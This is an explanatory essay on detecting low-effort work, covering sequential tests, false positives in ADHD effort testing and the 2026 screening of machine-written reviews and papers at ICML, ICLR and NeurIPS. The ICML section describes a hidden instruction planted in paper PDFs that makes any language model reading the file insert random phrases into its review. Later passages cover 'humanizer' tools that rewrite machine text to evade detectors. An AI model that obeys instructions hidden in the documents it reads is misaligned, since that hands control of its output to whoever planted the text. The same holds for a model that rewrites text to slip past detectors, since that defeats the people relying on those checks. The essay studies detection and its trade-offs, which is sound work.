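Waiting for 20 outputs is unnecessary when the first few already provide enough evidence. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, in which the evidence is updated after every observation and testing stops once it is strong enough for one conclusion or the other. The calculation is simple because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms.

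Suppose 1% of authors shirk on everything and the rest are genuine. An author's log odds of being a shirker start at ln(1/99), or −4.6. With the example detector, each flag adds ln 7, or 1.95, and each unflagged output adds ln(1/3), or −1.10. The overseer accuses an author when the total reaches 2.2, a probability of 90%, and clears the author when it falls to −6.9, or 0.1%. Four flags in a row are enough to accuse, and three unflagged outputs in a row are enough to clear. If the results are mixed, she keeps checking outputs until the total reaches one of the two thresholds.

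This test clears a genuine author after about four outputs on average, and takes about seven to reach a verdict on an author who shirks on everything. It catches about 95% of those shirkers and accuses about 0.04% of genuine authors. If errors are independent, a genuine author's chance of reaching the upper limit is at most 1 in 891, however long the process continues. A fixed six-flag rule has no such bound, because every genuine author who submits enough work eventually collects six flags.

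The test is built to find authors who shirk on everything, and it clears more than nine in ten of those who shirk at random on a fifth of their outputs. To look for these authors, the overseer has to change the values assigned to flagged and unflagged outputs. The detector flags 22% of their work, only 2.2 times the rate for genuine authors, so a flag adds 0.79 to the total and an unflagged output subtracts 0.14. On average, each of their outputs adds 0.06, about a seventeenth of what a full-time shirker's output adds in the original test. If 5% of authors shirk in this way, the overseer needs around 80 outputs to become 90% sure about one of them.

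Workers who know about such a test could do careful work until it clears them and then shirk. An overseer can limit this by keeping the test running or restarting it at random times, though each restart adds a small chance of falsely accusing a genuine author.

### Failing one effort test or two

Psychologists who assess adults for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have used the equivalent of author-level rules for years. Some people exaggerate their difficulties to get stimulant medication or extra time in exams, so an assessment often includes several effort tests. Dong, Koerts and colleagues (2023) summarize earlier research in *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*. Studies that counted a single failed test as a sign of underperformance reported rates from 15% to 49%, while those that required at least two failures mostly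 reported 9% to 19%. *Joint Factor Performance Validity?* (2025) puts the upper end of the two-failure range at 27%. Roor and colleagues list student samples in which only 9% to 11% failed a given test, so the lower end of the one-failure range is uncertain too.

Part of the gap between the two ranges comes from comparing different people who took different tests, so the gap does not measure the share of false positives that the stricter rule removes. Two studies avoid this problem by applying both rules to the same samples. In these samples, between 32% and 49% of people failed one particular memory test, and between 19% and 27% also failed a second test.

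Even within one sample, the people who fail one test and pass another are a mixture. Some are honest people whom the first test wrongly failed, and others are underperformers whom the second test missed. The table uses the typical error rates for such tests (a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 10%) and assumes independent errors:

| True share underperforming | Fail the first test | Fail both | Honest share of those who fail only the first |
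|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 6% | 79% |
| 30% | 28% | 15% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 24% | 30% |

The failure rate drops by about half in the middle row, but only half of the people no longer counted as failing are honest. In every row, the share who fail both tests is well below the true share who underperform. With these error rates, if 9% or 19% of people failed both tests, the true prevalence would be about 17% or 39%, respectively. These prevalence estimates are too high if honest people fail both tests more often than they would if the tests were independent.

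There is some reason to suspect they do. *Joint Factor Performance Validity?* examined 461 adults with suspected ADHD. Cognitive deficits and less education predicted failure on the same memory test that produced the 32% to 49% rates, but not on the study's other two effort tests, and the three tests did not reflect a single underlying trait. If the tests measure different things, honest people are less likely to fail two of them for the same reason, but someone who fakes only attention problems may also fail just one.

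The number of tests also matters. Bilder, Sugar and Hellemann (2014), in *Cumulative False Positive Rates Given Multiple Performance Validity Tests*, compare predictions for honest people who take eight tests, each with a false positive rate of 10%:

| Failures needed, out of 8 | Accused if errors are independent | Accused if scores correlate at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 44% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 20.2% |
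| 4 | 0.5% | 4.1% |

When tests are correlated, failures among honest people fall on fewer of them. An honest person is therefore less likely to fail at least one test but more likely to fail several, so rules that require several failures lose the most protection against false positives. Bilder and colleagues conclude that two failures in eight tests are not enough evidence. They also found that neither model fits the available data well, and recommend relying on studies of the particular combination of tests in use.

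*Determining whether false positive rates increase with performance validity test battery expansion* (2025) seems to show the opposite. Among 443 patients, 12.9% failed two tests when the researchers counted four tests and 11.9% when they counted eight, well below what simulations predicted. But adding tests can't reduce the number of people who fail at least two, so these figures must refer to exactly two failures. Another 42 patients (9.5%) reached two failures only when the researchers counted all eight tests. These patients were younger and did better on the other cognitive tests than those who failed more clearly, so it is uncertain how many were underperforming.

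In Dong and colleagues' data, the share of people flagged depends heavily on how many positive indicators the rule requires. Among 464 people referred for an ADHD assessment, 59% were positive on at least one of 17 indicators built into ordinary cognitive tests, about 30% on two or more, and about 10% on four or more. The average was 1.37 positive indicators per person. If these had been independent errors, equally likely for everyone, about 4% of people would have had four or more. The excess suggests that some people did poorly throughout, either because they were underperforming or because they had real impairments. Several indicators also came from the same test and so tended to be positive together.

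### Checking where low effort is more common

An overseer can also raise precision by running the detector only where low effort is more common. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 outputs come from a group with 10% prevalence and 8,000 from a group with 1%:

| Outputs checked | Correct flags | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 196 | 972 | 17% |
| Only the 2,000 at 10% prevalence | 140 | 180 | 44% |

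Restricting the check to the first group removes 81% of the false accusations and only 29% of the correct flags. But all the remaining false accusations fall on genuine workers in that group. Each of their outputs still has a 10% chance of being falsely flagged, while workers in the second group face no risk. The genuine workers in the first group have done nothing to deserve this, since the overseer checks them because of what others in their group do.

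If she doesn't use the time she saves to check these workers more often, they are no more likely to be wrongly accused than if she checked everyone, and far fewer people are wrongly accused overall. But being singled out is also a harm, and it can be serious when the group is a nationality or people who write in a second language. The objection is weaker when she selects by type of task and everyone takes turns at the tasks she checks, because the risk is then spread over all the workers.

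Targeting can also go wrong if the detector misreads one group's honest work more often, as in the earlier example of the two teams. If it flags 16% of a group's outputs, the prevalence there may be 10%. But if its false positive rate for that group is 15%, the prevalence is 1.8% and only 8% of the flags are correct. *Identifying Factors that Increase False-Positive Rates on Embedded Performance Validity Testing* (Finley, Tufty and colleagues, 2024) found differences of this kind among 517 adults who were referred for ADHD assessment and had passed other validity tests. Indicators are usually set to fail no more than 10% of honest people, but those without race-adjusted cutoffs failed about 14%. The true rates may be higher, because the study excluded anyone who had failed the other tests, including honest people.

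Once the overseer checks only one group, every case she finds comes from that group, so her records will seem to support her choice. To guard against this, she can audit a small random sample from everyone. She can also use group prevalence only to decide which outputs to examine, and require equally strong evidence for an accusation in any group. In the example, an independent second check with the error rates given earlier would cut the false accusations in the targeted group from 180 to 9 while keeping 126 of the 140 correct flags.

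## How three AI conferences screened for machine-written work

For their 2026 meetings, the machine-learning conferences ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS searched reviews or papers for text written by language models. The flagged share ranged from about 1% of reviews at ICML to 31% of one group of papers at NeurIPS. None of the conferences measured effort. Machine-written text is only a proxy for low-effort output, and neither is the same as text that breaks a conference's rules.

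*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two policies. The conference assigned reviewers to one or the other based partly on their preferences. Policy A bans language models. Policy B lets reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to write the review.

| What the reviewer did | Machine-written | Breaks Policy A | Breaks Policy B | Low-effort |
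|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read closely, wrote a review, had a model fix the grammar | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Read closely, listed her points, had a model write them up | Mostly | Yes | Probably | No |
| Uploaded the paper and submitted the model's output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skimmed the abstract and typed a few vague sentences | No | No | No | Yes |

A detector of machine-written text can't catch the reviewer in the last row, however accurate it is.

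### Hidden phrases at ICML

ICML's organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every paper under review. A person reading the paper would not normally see it, but it directed any language model that read the file to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews, all checked by a person, from 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. These made up about 1% of all reviews.

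Most detectors of machine-written text look for features that are rare in human writing, so their false positive rates depend on how people write, and they repeatedly flag anyone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that ICML adapted, which avoids this problem because the organizers choose what to look for at random. If a human-written review happens to contain *m* phrases from a list of *W*, the chance that the organizers drew one of them is *m*/*W*, whatever the reviewer's style. Adding these chances over all reviews gives an upper limit on the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false flag in the whole conference. If the limit is too high, the method sets aside the reviews or phrases with the most matches before anyone looks up which phrases the organizers drew.

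The usual correction for running many tests would not work here, because it gives every review an equal share of the permitted error. With 10,000 reviews, a list of 110,000 invented citations and a permitted error of 1%, each review could contain at most 0.11 citations from the list. A review must contain at least one to be flagged, so the organizers could never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues' method only requires that the 10,000 reviews contain no more than 1,100 matches in total.

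Drawing two phrases makes a coincidence far less likely, since a list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs. As an invented example, suppose that 40,000 human-written reviews each contained nine phrases from the list, which make 36 pairs. Each review would have a 36 in 14.4 billion chance of being falsely flagged, and the chance of at least one false flag among all 40,000 would be about 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues give the same figure for the real reviews under Policy A. A simpler watermark in Rao and colleagues' paper, an opening phrase drawn from 1,200 possibilities, could falsely flag as many as 67 of 80,000 human reviews.

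The expected number of false flags from the watermark was about 0.0001 across ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews, so precision stays near 100% even at low prevalence. If only one review had been machine-written, and the watermark had an 80% chance of catching it, a flag would still have been 99.99% likely to be right. The running example's false positive rate of 10% would have produced about 8,000 false flags, ten times the number of reviews that ICML caught. Even a rate of 0.1% would have produced about 80.

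This guarantee covers only false flags that arise by coincidence. A reviewer who notices the hidden text might quote it in a complaint, for example, and the human check was there to catch such cases. A flag also doesn't show how much of the review the model wrote.

The flag rate is a much poorer guide to how many reviewers used a model. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time when given the PDF. The watermark's true positive rate is lower, because some reviewers will have removed the instruction, reworded the output or asked the model about the paper without uploading it. The trap was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Dividing the 1% flag rate by 80% gives a prevalence of about 1.25%, but this assumes that every machine-written review came from a reviewer who uploaded the file and left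 the phrases in. If half did, prevalence was 2.5%, and if only a tenth did, it was 12.5%.

The 1% is also a share of all reviews, though ICML acted only on those under Policy A. If half the reviews were under Policy A, these estimates would all double for that group. This uncertainty doesn't affect precision, because missed cases don't make the flags less reliable.

ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It requires each submission to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 reviewers it caught were serving under this rule. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of how an author had reviewed, not how the papers were written. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 2% of authors were caught, but the 2% is a share of papers.

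It is less clear how many of the 506 reviewers had shirked. The essay *AI's latest casualty* argues that 51 of them, whom ICML caught using a model in more than half of their reviews, had probably outsourced their thinking. That suspicion is reasonable, since repeated use is harder to explain as a lapse, but the watermark shows only that a model processed the paper and that its words ended up in the review. Agarwal and colleagues decline to judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

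### The 21% estimate at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can analyze them. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran his company Pangram's detector on the ICLR 2026 reviews, and it classified 15,899 as fully machine-written. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives the total as about 75,800 reviews, so the flagged reviews make up 21%. Semafor also reported the percentage. This coverage is independent of Pangram but repeats its estimate without testing it.

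As a negative control, Emi ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It classified none of them as fully machine-written and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by a machine. Even if it wrongly classified one in 10,000 human reviews as fully machine-written, it would flag only about eight of 75,800 by mistake. Purely human reviews can therefore account for only a tiny part of the 15,899.

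But ICLR allowed reviewers to use a language model for spelling and grammar, and the 2022 reviews contain no examples of this. The control shows how rarely the detector mistakes human writing for a machine's, but not how it classifies human reviews that a machine has polished. Emi's results suggest that many reviews had mixed authorship, since more than half of the 2026 reviews showed some machine involvement.

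Emi also found that reviews with more machine involvement gave higher scores. He reasons that using a model only to reword a reviewer's opinion would leave the average score unchanged, so reviewers must have let the model judge the papers too. This suggests low effort in the group as a whole, but the pattern could also arise if lenient reviewers are more likely to use a model, and it doesn't show which reviewers let the model decide.

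In its first response, ICLR promised to use detectors only to choose what to examine, and to act against papers only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. According to its later retrospective, the organizers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs (who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers) only about reviews that both detectors classified as entirely machine-written. The area chairs treated this as one sign of low quality, like an unusually short review. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly reported for low quality will lose their place in the reviewer pool. The retrospective doesn't give the number of reviews that both detectors flagged, so it can't be used to check the 21% figure.

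For papers, the organizers also searched for references to works that don't exist. Their software had a high false positive rate and would flag references to real works, such as a foreign paper whose title the authors had translated into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. An invented reference is closer to evidence of low effort than machine-like prose is, because anyone who had looked up the work would have noticed that it didn't exist.

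### Tests on polished reviews

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, supply the comparison missing from Emi's control. They took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce versions with different amounts of human input. They then tested five detectors. For the two commercial ones, these are the shares that each detector labeled "AI", not "mixed" or "human", on the harder part of the data, which covers more models and prompts:

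| Review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Same, with extra reviewing advice in the prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Expanded by a model from a human reviewer's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by a human, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by a human | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The best of the three open-source detectors caught only about 70% of the fully machine-written reviews and flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

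These results support Emi's claim that Pangram rarely flags purely human reviews, but they can't establish a rate as low as one in 10,000. Even if the researchers had tested all 3,499 human reviews without a flag, the true rate could be as high as 0.09%, or 65 wrongly flagged reviews at ICLR's scale. The detectors may also have seen these old reviews in training. Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop the watermark and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, so the test is independent of the detection companies but not of the watermark, a rival method.

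Careful polishing can't explain most of the 21%. Even if reviewers had carefully polished all 75,800 reviews with a model, Pangram would have labeled about 2,350 of them "AI", or 15% of the number it flagged. Less careful polishing could explain much more. When the polishing prompt included the paper itself, set a generous word limit or didn't include an instruction to preserve the content, models tended to add new points, and Pangram labeled around 20% of such reviews "AI". If reviewers had polished a third of all reviews this way, that would account for about a third of the flags.

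The third row of the table shows most clearly how machine-written work differs from low-effort work. Saha and colleagues took the main points from real human reviews, about 163 words on average, and had a model expand them to about 679. Pangram labels more than nine in ten of these expanded reviews "AI", although their judgments come from someone who read the paper. It gives the same label to a machine-written review from someone who never read the paper. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% may include many reviews of mixed authorship and so overstate how many reviewers broke the rules.

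Allowing polishing also creates a base rate problem that a complete ban avoids. Suppose reviewers carefully polish 30% of reviews, as the rules permit. With Pangram's error rates, 95% of flags are correct if 20% of reviews are fully machine-written, but only about half are correct if 1% are. ICML's surveys suggest that polishing is even more common, since about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model for it. If 70% of reviewers who followed the rules polished their reviews, a detector like Pangram would falsely flag about 2.2% of rule-following reviews, more than twice the share of reviews that ICML caught with its watermark. The 70% is rough because the surveys had only 224 responses from 1,600 invitations. Agarwal and colleagues recognized that allowing polishing would rule out certain detectors, but allowed it under Policy B because about 40% of respondents said a ban would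 hamper them.

Saha and colleagues also tested a commercial "humanizer", a tool that rewrites machine text to evade detection. It cut the share of fully machine-written reviews that Pangram labeled "AI" from 100% to 44.6%, with another 48.2% labeled "mixed". Organizers enforcing a complete ban could act on both labels and still catch 93%. GPTZero still detected 87% of the humanized reviews. But reviewers who polished their own text and then humanized it to avoid a false flag would have made one far more likely, because GPTZero labeled 66% of polished human reviews "AI" after humanizing.

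Chicago Booth describes an audit of detectors on more general text, in which Pangram was the only detector to meet the researchers' standard on all four language models they tested. The researchers suggest that each institution cap the share of human writing it flags, for example at 0.5%. At a conference with 75,000 human-written reviews, that cap would permit 375 false accusations.

### Position papers at NeurIPS

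NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In 2026, the track's rules required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The track's chairs checked submissions with the detector Pangram, which splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window with an estimated chance above 75% of containing machine-written text. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged. According to NeurIPS (2026), 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2%, scored 100%. A paper with that score may still contain human-written text, since a window can be flagged when only part of it is machine-written.

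The chairs found this number surprisingly high and compared it with other sets of papers:

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
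| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

The negative control was the 2022 papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. The detector flagged none of the 159 papers, which by the rule of three is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.9%, or 18 of 969 submissions. The chairs also cite audits that put the rate below 0.1%, or about one submission. Even 18 false positives would be a small share of the flagged submissions. As at ICLR, the control provides little evidence about papers with permitted copy-editing, because its papers predate ChatGPT.

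Long windows can exaggerate small amounts of machine writing, so the chairs tried shorter ones. To see how much detection they would lose, they had ChatGPT write ten position papers:

| Window | Average score | Papers scoring at least 50% | Papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

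They chose windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. If all the submissions in the original 42.7% had resembled the ten test papers, about 30% of submissions would still have scored at least 90%. The actual share was lower, which suggests that many of those submissions mixed human and machine writing, although the 30% estimate is very uncertain because it relies on recall measured on ten papers.

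The chairs also tested how Pangram treats different uses of AI. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 proofread, copy-edit, rewrite or replace it. Pangram flagged none of the permissible versions and flagged the clearly impermissible ones. When the model completed a partly human passage, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less. These results favor the detector, but ten samples are too few to rule out a small false positive rate. If Pangram flagged 3.1% of polished passages, as it did with polished reviews, all ten would still pass about 73% of the time.

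A paper's overall score protects better against false flags than a verdict on a single passage. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 short windows, and the detector must flag 48 of them for the paper to score 80%. If each window had an independent 3% chance of being wrongly flagged, a human-written paper would almost never score that high. But the windows in one paper share an author and often an editing tool, so their errors are not independent. The ten passages in the test came from ten different papers, so it couldn't measure how closely errors within a paper are related.

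The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Outcome | Score | Extra condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection, normally without appeal | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejection, normally without appeal | At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above 80%, or another rejected paper | 79 |
| Rejection, normally without appeal | At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |
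| Request for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

In total, NeurIPS rejected 178 papers outright (18.4%) and asked the authors of another 123 (12.7%) for evidence.

The published numbers don't all match. The total is 969 submissions in the text and 971 in the comparison table, a minor difference. More importantly, 12.7% of submissions, or about 123 papers, scored at least 90% with the shorter windows, but the table of outcomes lists only 77. The chairs may have counted the other 46 among the 79 papers that met an extra condition. If so, the extra conditions decided the outcome for only 33 papers scoring from 80% to 90%, not 79. The number of requests for evidence is also 123, which may be a coincidence or the result of someone copying a figure into the wrong place.

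The extra conditions are weaker corroboration than they appear. If the detector mistakes an author's style for AI writing in one paper, it may do the same in her second. A false declaration of no AI use makes a real violation worse, but an author whose paper scored high by mistake would also have declared that she used none, and her truthful declaration would lower the score needed to reject the paper from 90% to 50%. The FAccT control suggests that such mistakes are rare, since none of its papers reached even 50%.

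With the shorter windows, Pangram flagged at least half of the text in 604 papers, about 62% of submissions. NeurIPS acted on 301 of these and apparently allowed the other 300 or so to continue.

### Evidence and consequences

The three conferences differed most in how well the consequences of a flag matched the evidence behind it:

| | ICML reviews | ICLR reviews | NeurIPS position papers |
|---|---|---|---|
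| What the flag detects | Phrases planted in the paper | Machine-like text | Machine-like text |
| Share flagged | About 1% | 21%, by Pangram's estimate | 31%, counting requests for evidence |
| Basis for the false positive rate | Random draw of the phrases | Reviews from 2022 | 159 papers from 2022 and outside audits |
| Evidence on permitted AI use | Not needed under a complete ban | Saha and colleagues' later tests | Ten short passages |
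| Consequence | Deletion of the review and rejection of the reviewer's own papers | A closer look by an area chair | Rejection, or a request for proof |

ICML imposed a severe penalty, and its evidence was strong enough to justify that, at least for the narrow claim that the reviewer had used a model. ICLR had weaker evidence and used it only to decide what to examine more closely. NeurIPS rejected papers based on a text detector's score, usually without appeal. Its evidence is strong for papers that a machine mostly wrote, but weaker for human-written papers that were heavily edited.

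Authors whom NeurIPS asked for evidence had until June 15, 2026, to supply an online version history. They had to show the paper before and after the most substantial AI edits and include an analysis showing that the AI had added no new content and that people had checked the result. The chairs were willing to consider equivalent evidence, but an author who had drafted offline and kept no old versions would have struggled to prove her innocence. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes a rejected author's complaint on Reddit and a wider dispute about false positives and the use of a closed-source detector. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many appeals succeeded, so there is no public count of confirmed false accusations. Such a count would leave out most of the 178 papers that NeurIPS rejected outright, because their authors could not normally appeal.

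At ICML, some reviewers wrote to the organizers to admit the violation. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how many disputed it. Shah told The Transmitter that researchers overwhelmingly supported the check because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in machine-written text "without putting any effort" (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

NeurIPS later also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden text because he converts papers to Word documents before reviewing them. He wrongly assumed that the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and he initially rejected the first paper. He reversed the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper, but he fears that other reviewers may not have noticed. When reviewers asked about the text, NeurIPS told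 them not to penalize the papers.

The phrases NeurIPS used may also be more likely than ICML's to produce false positives. They included "The claims of the paper", which many people might write unprompted. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey told The Transmitter that she had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If every paper contained the same phrases, NeurIPS did not draw them at random for each one, and Rao and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. The false positive rate would then depend on how often human reviewers use those phrases. NeurIPS declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the check less effective.

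## Penalties, incentives and their effect on prevalence

A penalty can discourage shirking even if most of the people penalized did nothing wrong. Deterrence depends on how much more often the detector flags shirked work than genuine work. The share of accusations that are correct, which is the detector's precision, also depends on how common shirking is.

### When effort pays

Suppose each flag costs a worker a penalty *L*, and doing the task properly costs her *c* in time and trouble. If she shirks, she loses *L* × TPR on average. If she works, she loses *c* + *L* × FPR. Working is cheaper when

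*L* × (TPR − FPR) > *c*

If the detector's error rates are fixed, the penalty needed to make effort worthwhile doesn't depend on prevalence, because a worker's own risk of a flag doesn't depend on what her colleagues do. The detector in the running example flags 70% of low-effort outputs and 10% of genuine ones, so genuine effort lowers the risk of a flag by 60 percentage points. If effort costs $3 per output, it is worthwhile when the penalty exceeds $5 ($3 / 0.6). With a $6 penalty, a shirker loses an average of $4.20 per output, while a genuine worker loses $3.60, including the cost of her effort.

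If this penalty works on nearly everyone and only 1% of 10,000 outputs are low-effort, the detector still raises 1,060 flags, which bring in $6,360 in penalties. Genuine workers pay $5,940 of that, or 93%. The penalties keep most people working, but a manager who inferred from a flag that a worker had shirked would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, derive the same condition for crime. In their model, to minimize crime, a court should convict whenever the evidence is at least as likely to come from a guilty person as from an innocent one, however common crime is. The cost rule for accusations, by contrast, required evidence 99 times as likely to come from a shirker as from a non-shirker when prevalence was 1% and both kinds of error were equally bad.

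For the detector with an AUC of 0.75, the best threshold for deterrence is very different from the one that makes the fewest errors. The threshold that deters best for a given penalty flags 68.3% of low-effort outputs and 31.7% of genuine ones. At that threshold, a penalty of 2.7 times the cost of effort is enough to deter shirking, but precision at 1% prevalence is only 2%. The threshold that makes the fewest errors at that prevalence has a precision above 50%, but it catches so few shirkers that the penalty would have to be more than 100,000 times the cost of effort.

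A larger penalty with a stricter threshold can be easier on genuine workers. The smallest penalty that deters is *c* / (TPR − FPR), so a genuine worker's average loss to false flags is

FPR × *c* / (TPR − FPR) = *c* / (likelihood ratio − 1)

At the lenient threshold above, a genuine worker's average loss is 87% of the cost of effort. If the overseer allows a false positive rate of only 1%, the detector catches 8.5% of low-effort outputs. The penalty must then rise to 13 times the cost of effort, but a genuine worker's average loss falls to 13% of that cost, though the few who are falsely flagged lose much more. ICML's watermark avoided most of this conflict because it combined a severe penalty with a false positive rate close to zero.

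### How genuine workers may respond

An average loss of $0.60 per output might not drive many people away, but false flags are rarely spread evenly among workers. The detector flags 55% of the genuine outputs from the worker with a terse style. With a $6 penalty, each genuine output costs her $3 in effort and, on average, $3.30 in penalties, for a total of $6.30. If she shirked and the detector caught her every time, she would lose only $6 per output, so the penalty gives her a reason to shirk or quit.

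She could also learn to write in a way that avoids flags, for example by padding her answers. This makes her work worse to read, and shirkers can do it too. Suppose a rewriting tool costs $0.20 per output and cuts the detector's true positive rate on shirked work from 70% to 30%. A shirker's average loss falls to $2, below the $3.60 that a genuine worker loses. The penalty would have to exceed $14 to make effort worthwhile again, and false flags would then cost a genuine worker $1.40 per output. Deterrence therefore depends on the detector's true positive rate for people who are trying to evade it.

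### Successful deterrence lowers precision

In Jung and colleagues' model, people differ in how much they gain from crime, so the crime rate depends on the court's rule. The same reasoning applies to shirking. Suppose the cost of effort varies evenly across workers from $0 to $4 per output. Everyone whose cost exceeds 0.6 × *L* shirks:

| Penalty | Prevalence | Precision | False accusations per 10,000 outputs | Penalties paid by genuine workers |
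|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 70% | 94% | 300 | $600 |
| $4.00 | 40% | 82% | 600 | $2,400 |
| $6.00 | 10% | 44% | 900 | $5,400 |
| $6.60 | 1% | 6.6% | 990 | $6,534 |

As the penalty rises, more people work and fewer shirk, so more people are at risk of a false accusation and the detector's precision falls. An overseer who judged her policy by its precision would therefore think it was failing even though it had reduced shirking. Her estimate of prevalence also applies only to the penalty in force when she made it. If she saw that 1% of outputs were low-effort and dropped the penalty as unnecessary, shirking would return.

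In Jung and colleagues' model, the best policy applies the same standard of evidence to everyone, even if one group commits more crime. Convicting members of that group on weaker evidence would increase crime, because people can change their own conduct but not their group's crime rate. Accepting weaker evidence raises the chance of conviction more for the innocent than for the guilty, so members of the group gain less by obeying the law. A common standard equalizes the groups' true and false positive rates but generally leaves precision unequal. This result requires the evidence to be equally reliable for every group, so it can fail for a detector that misreads one group's honest work more often.

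### An inspection game

So far the overseer has applied a fixed rule. If she decides each time whether a check is worth the trouble, her decisions depend on how much people shirk, and their decisions depend on how often she checks. Suppose a trusted check costs her $2 and finding a low-effort output is worth $40. Effort costs the worker $3, and getting caught costs $30. In the table, the overseer's figures are what she gains or loses by checking:

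| | Overseer checks | Overseer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Worker makes an effort | Worker −$3, overseer −$2 | Worker −$3, overseer $0 |
| Worker shirks | Worker −$30, overseer +$38 | Worker $0, overseer $0 |

If nobody shirked, the overseer would stop checking. If she never checked, everyone would shirk, and she would start again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides mix their choices. The worker is indifferent when the chance of a check times $30 equals $3, so the overseer checks 10% of outputs. The overseer is indifferent when the share of shirking times $40 equals $2, so 5% of outputs are low-effort. In general,

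share checked = cost of effort / penalty

share of shirking = cost of a check / value of finding a low-effort output

The size of the penalty doesn't affect how often workers shirk. If the company doubles it to $60, the overseer needs to check only 5% of outputs to keep workers indifferent between working and shirking, and the shirking rate stays at 5%. Cheaper checks do reduce shirking, because they make checking worthwhile even when shirking is rarer.

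A detector has a similar effect. Suppose the overseer can run the example detector for free and check only flagged outputs. She is indifferent between checking a flagged output and skipping it when 5% of flags are correct, at a prevalence of about 0.75%. To keep workers indifferent between working and shirking, she has to check one flagged output in seven. For 10,000 outputs, that is about 150 checks instead of 1,000, and shirking falls from 5% to below 1%. Although 95% of the flags are false, no genuine workers are penalized, because the trusted check clears them.

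The overseer could do better still by committing to check slightly more than 10% of outputs at random, whatever she expects to find. Shirking would then never be worthwhile, and the checks would cost about $2,000 per 10,000 outputs. With neither this commitment nor a detector, she would miss about 450 low-effort outputs per 10,000. The commitment may be hard to keep, because checks that find nothing look like a waste of money.

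Paying inspectors for each case they find creates a different problem. Jung and colleagues extend their model to include police who want as many successful inspections as possible. These police concentrate on the group with more crime until the groups' crime rates are equal. This allocation can minimize or maximize total crime, depending on how people respond to risk.

### When everyone can agree on no effort

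With a peer-based detector, the deterrence condition depends on prevalence, because the detector's error rates depend on what other workers do. In the earlier example of workers copying from one chatbot, genuine workers scored below copiers once copiers made up more than a third of the crowd, so a penalty for low scores would then encourage copying.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this weakness affects peer prediction in general. They consider students who grade each other's essays. Each student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at an easily seen feature, such as its length or number of grammatical mistakes. Students who all grade by the same easy feature will agree with each other, perhaps more than careful readers would.

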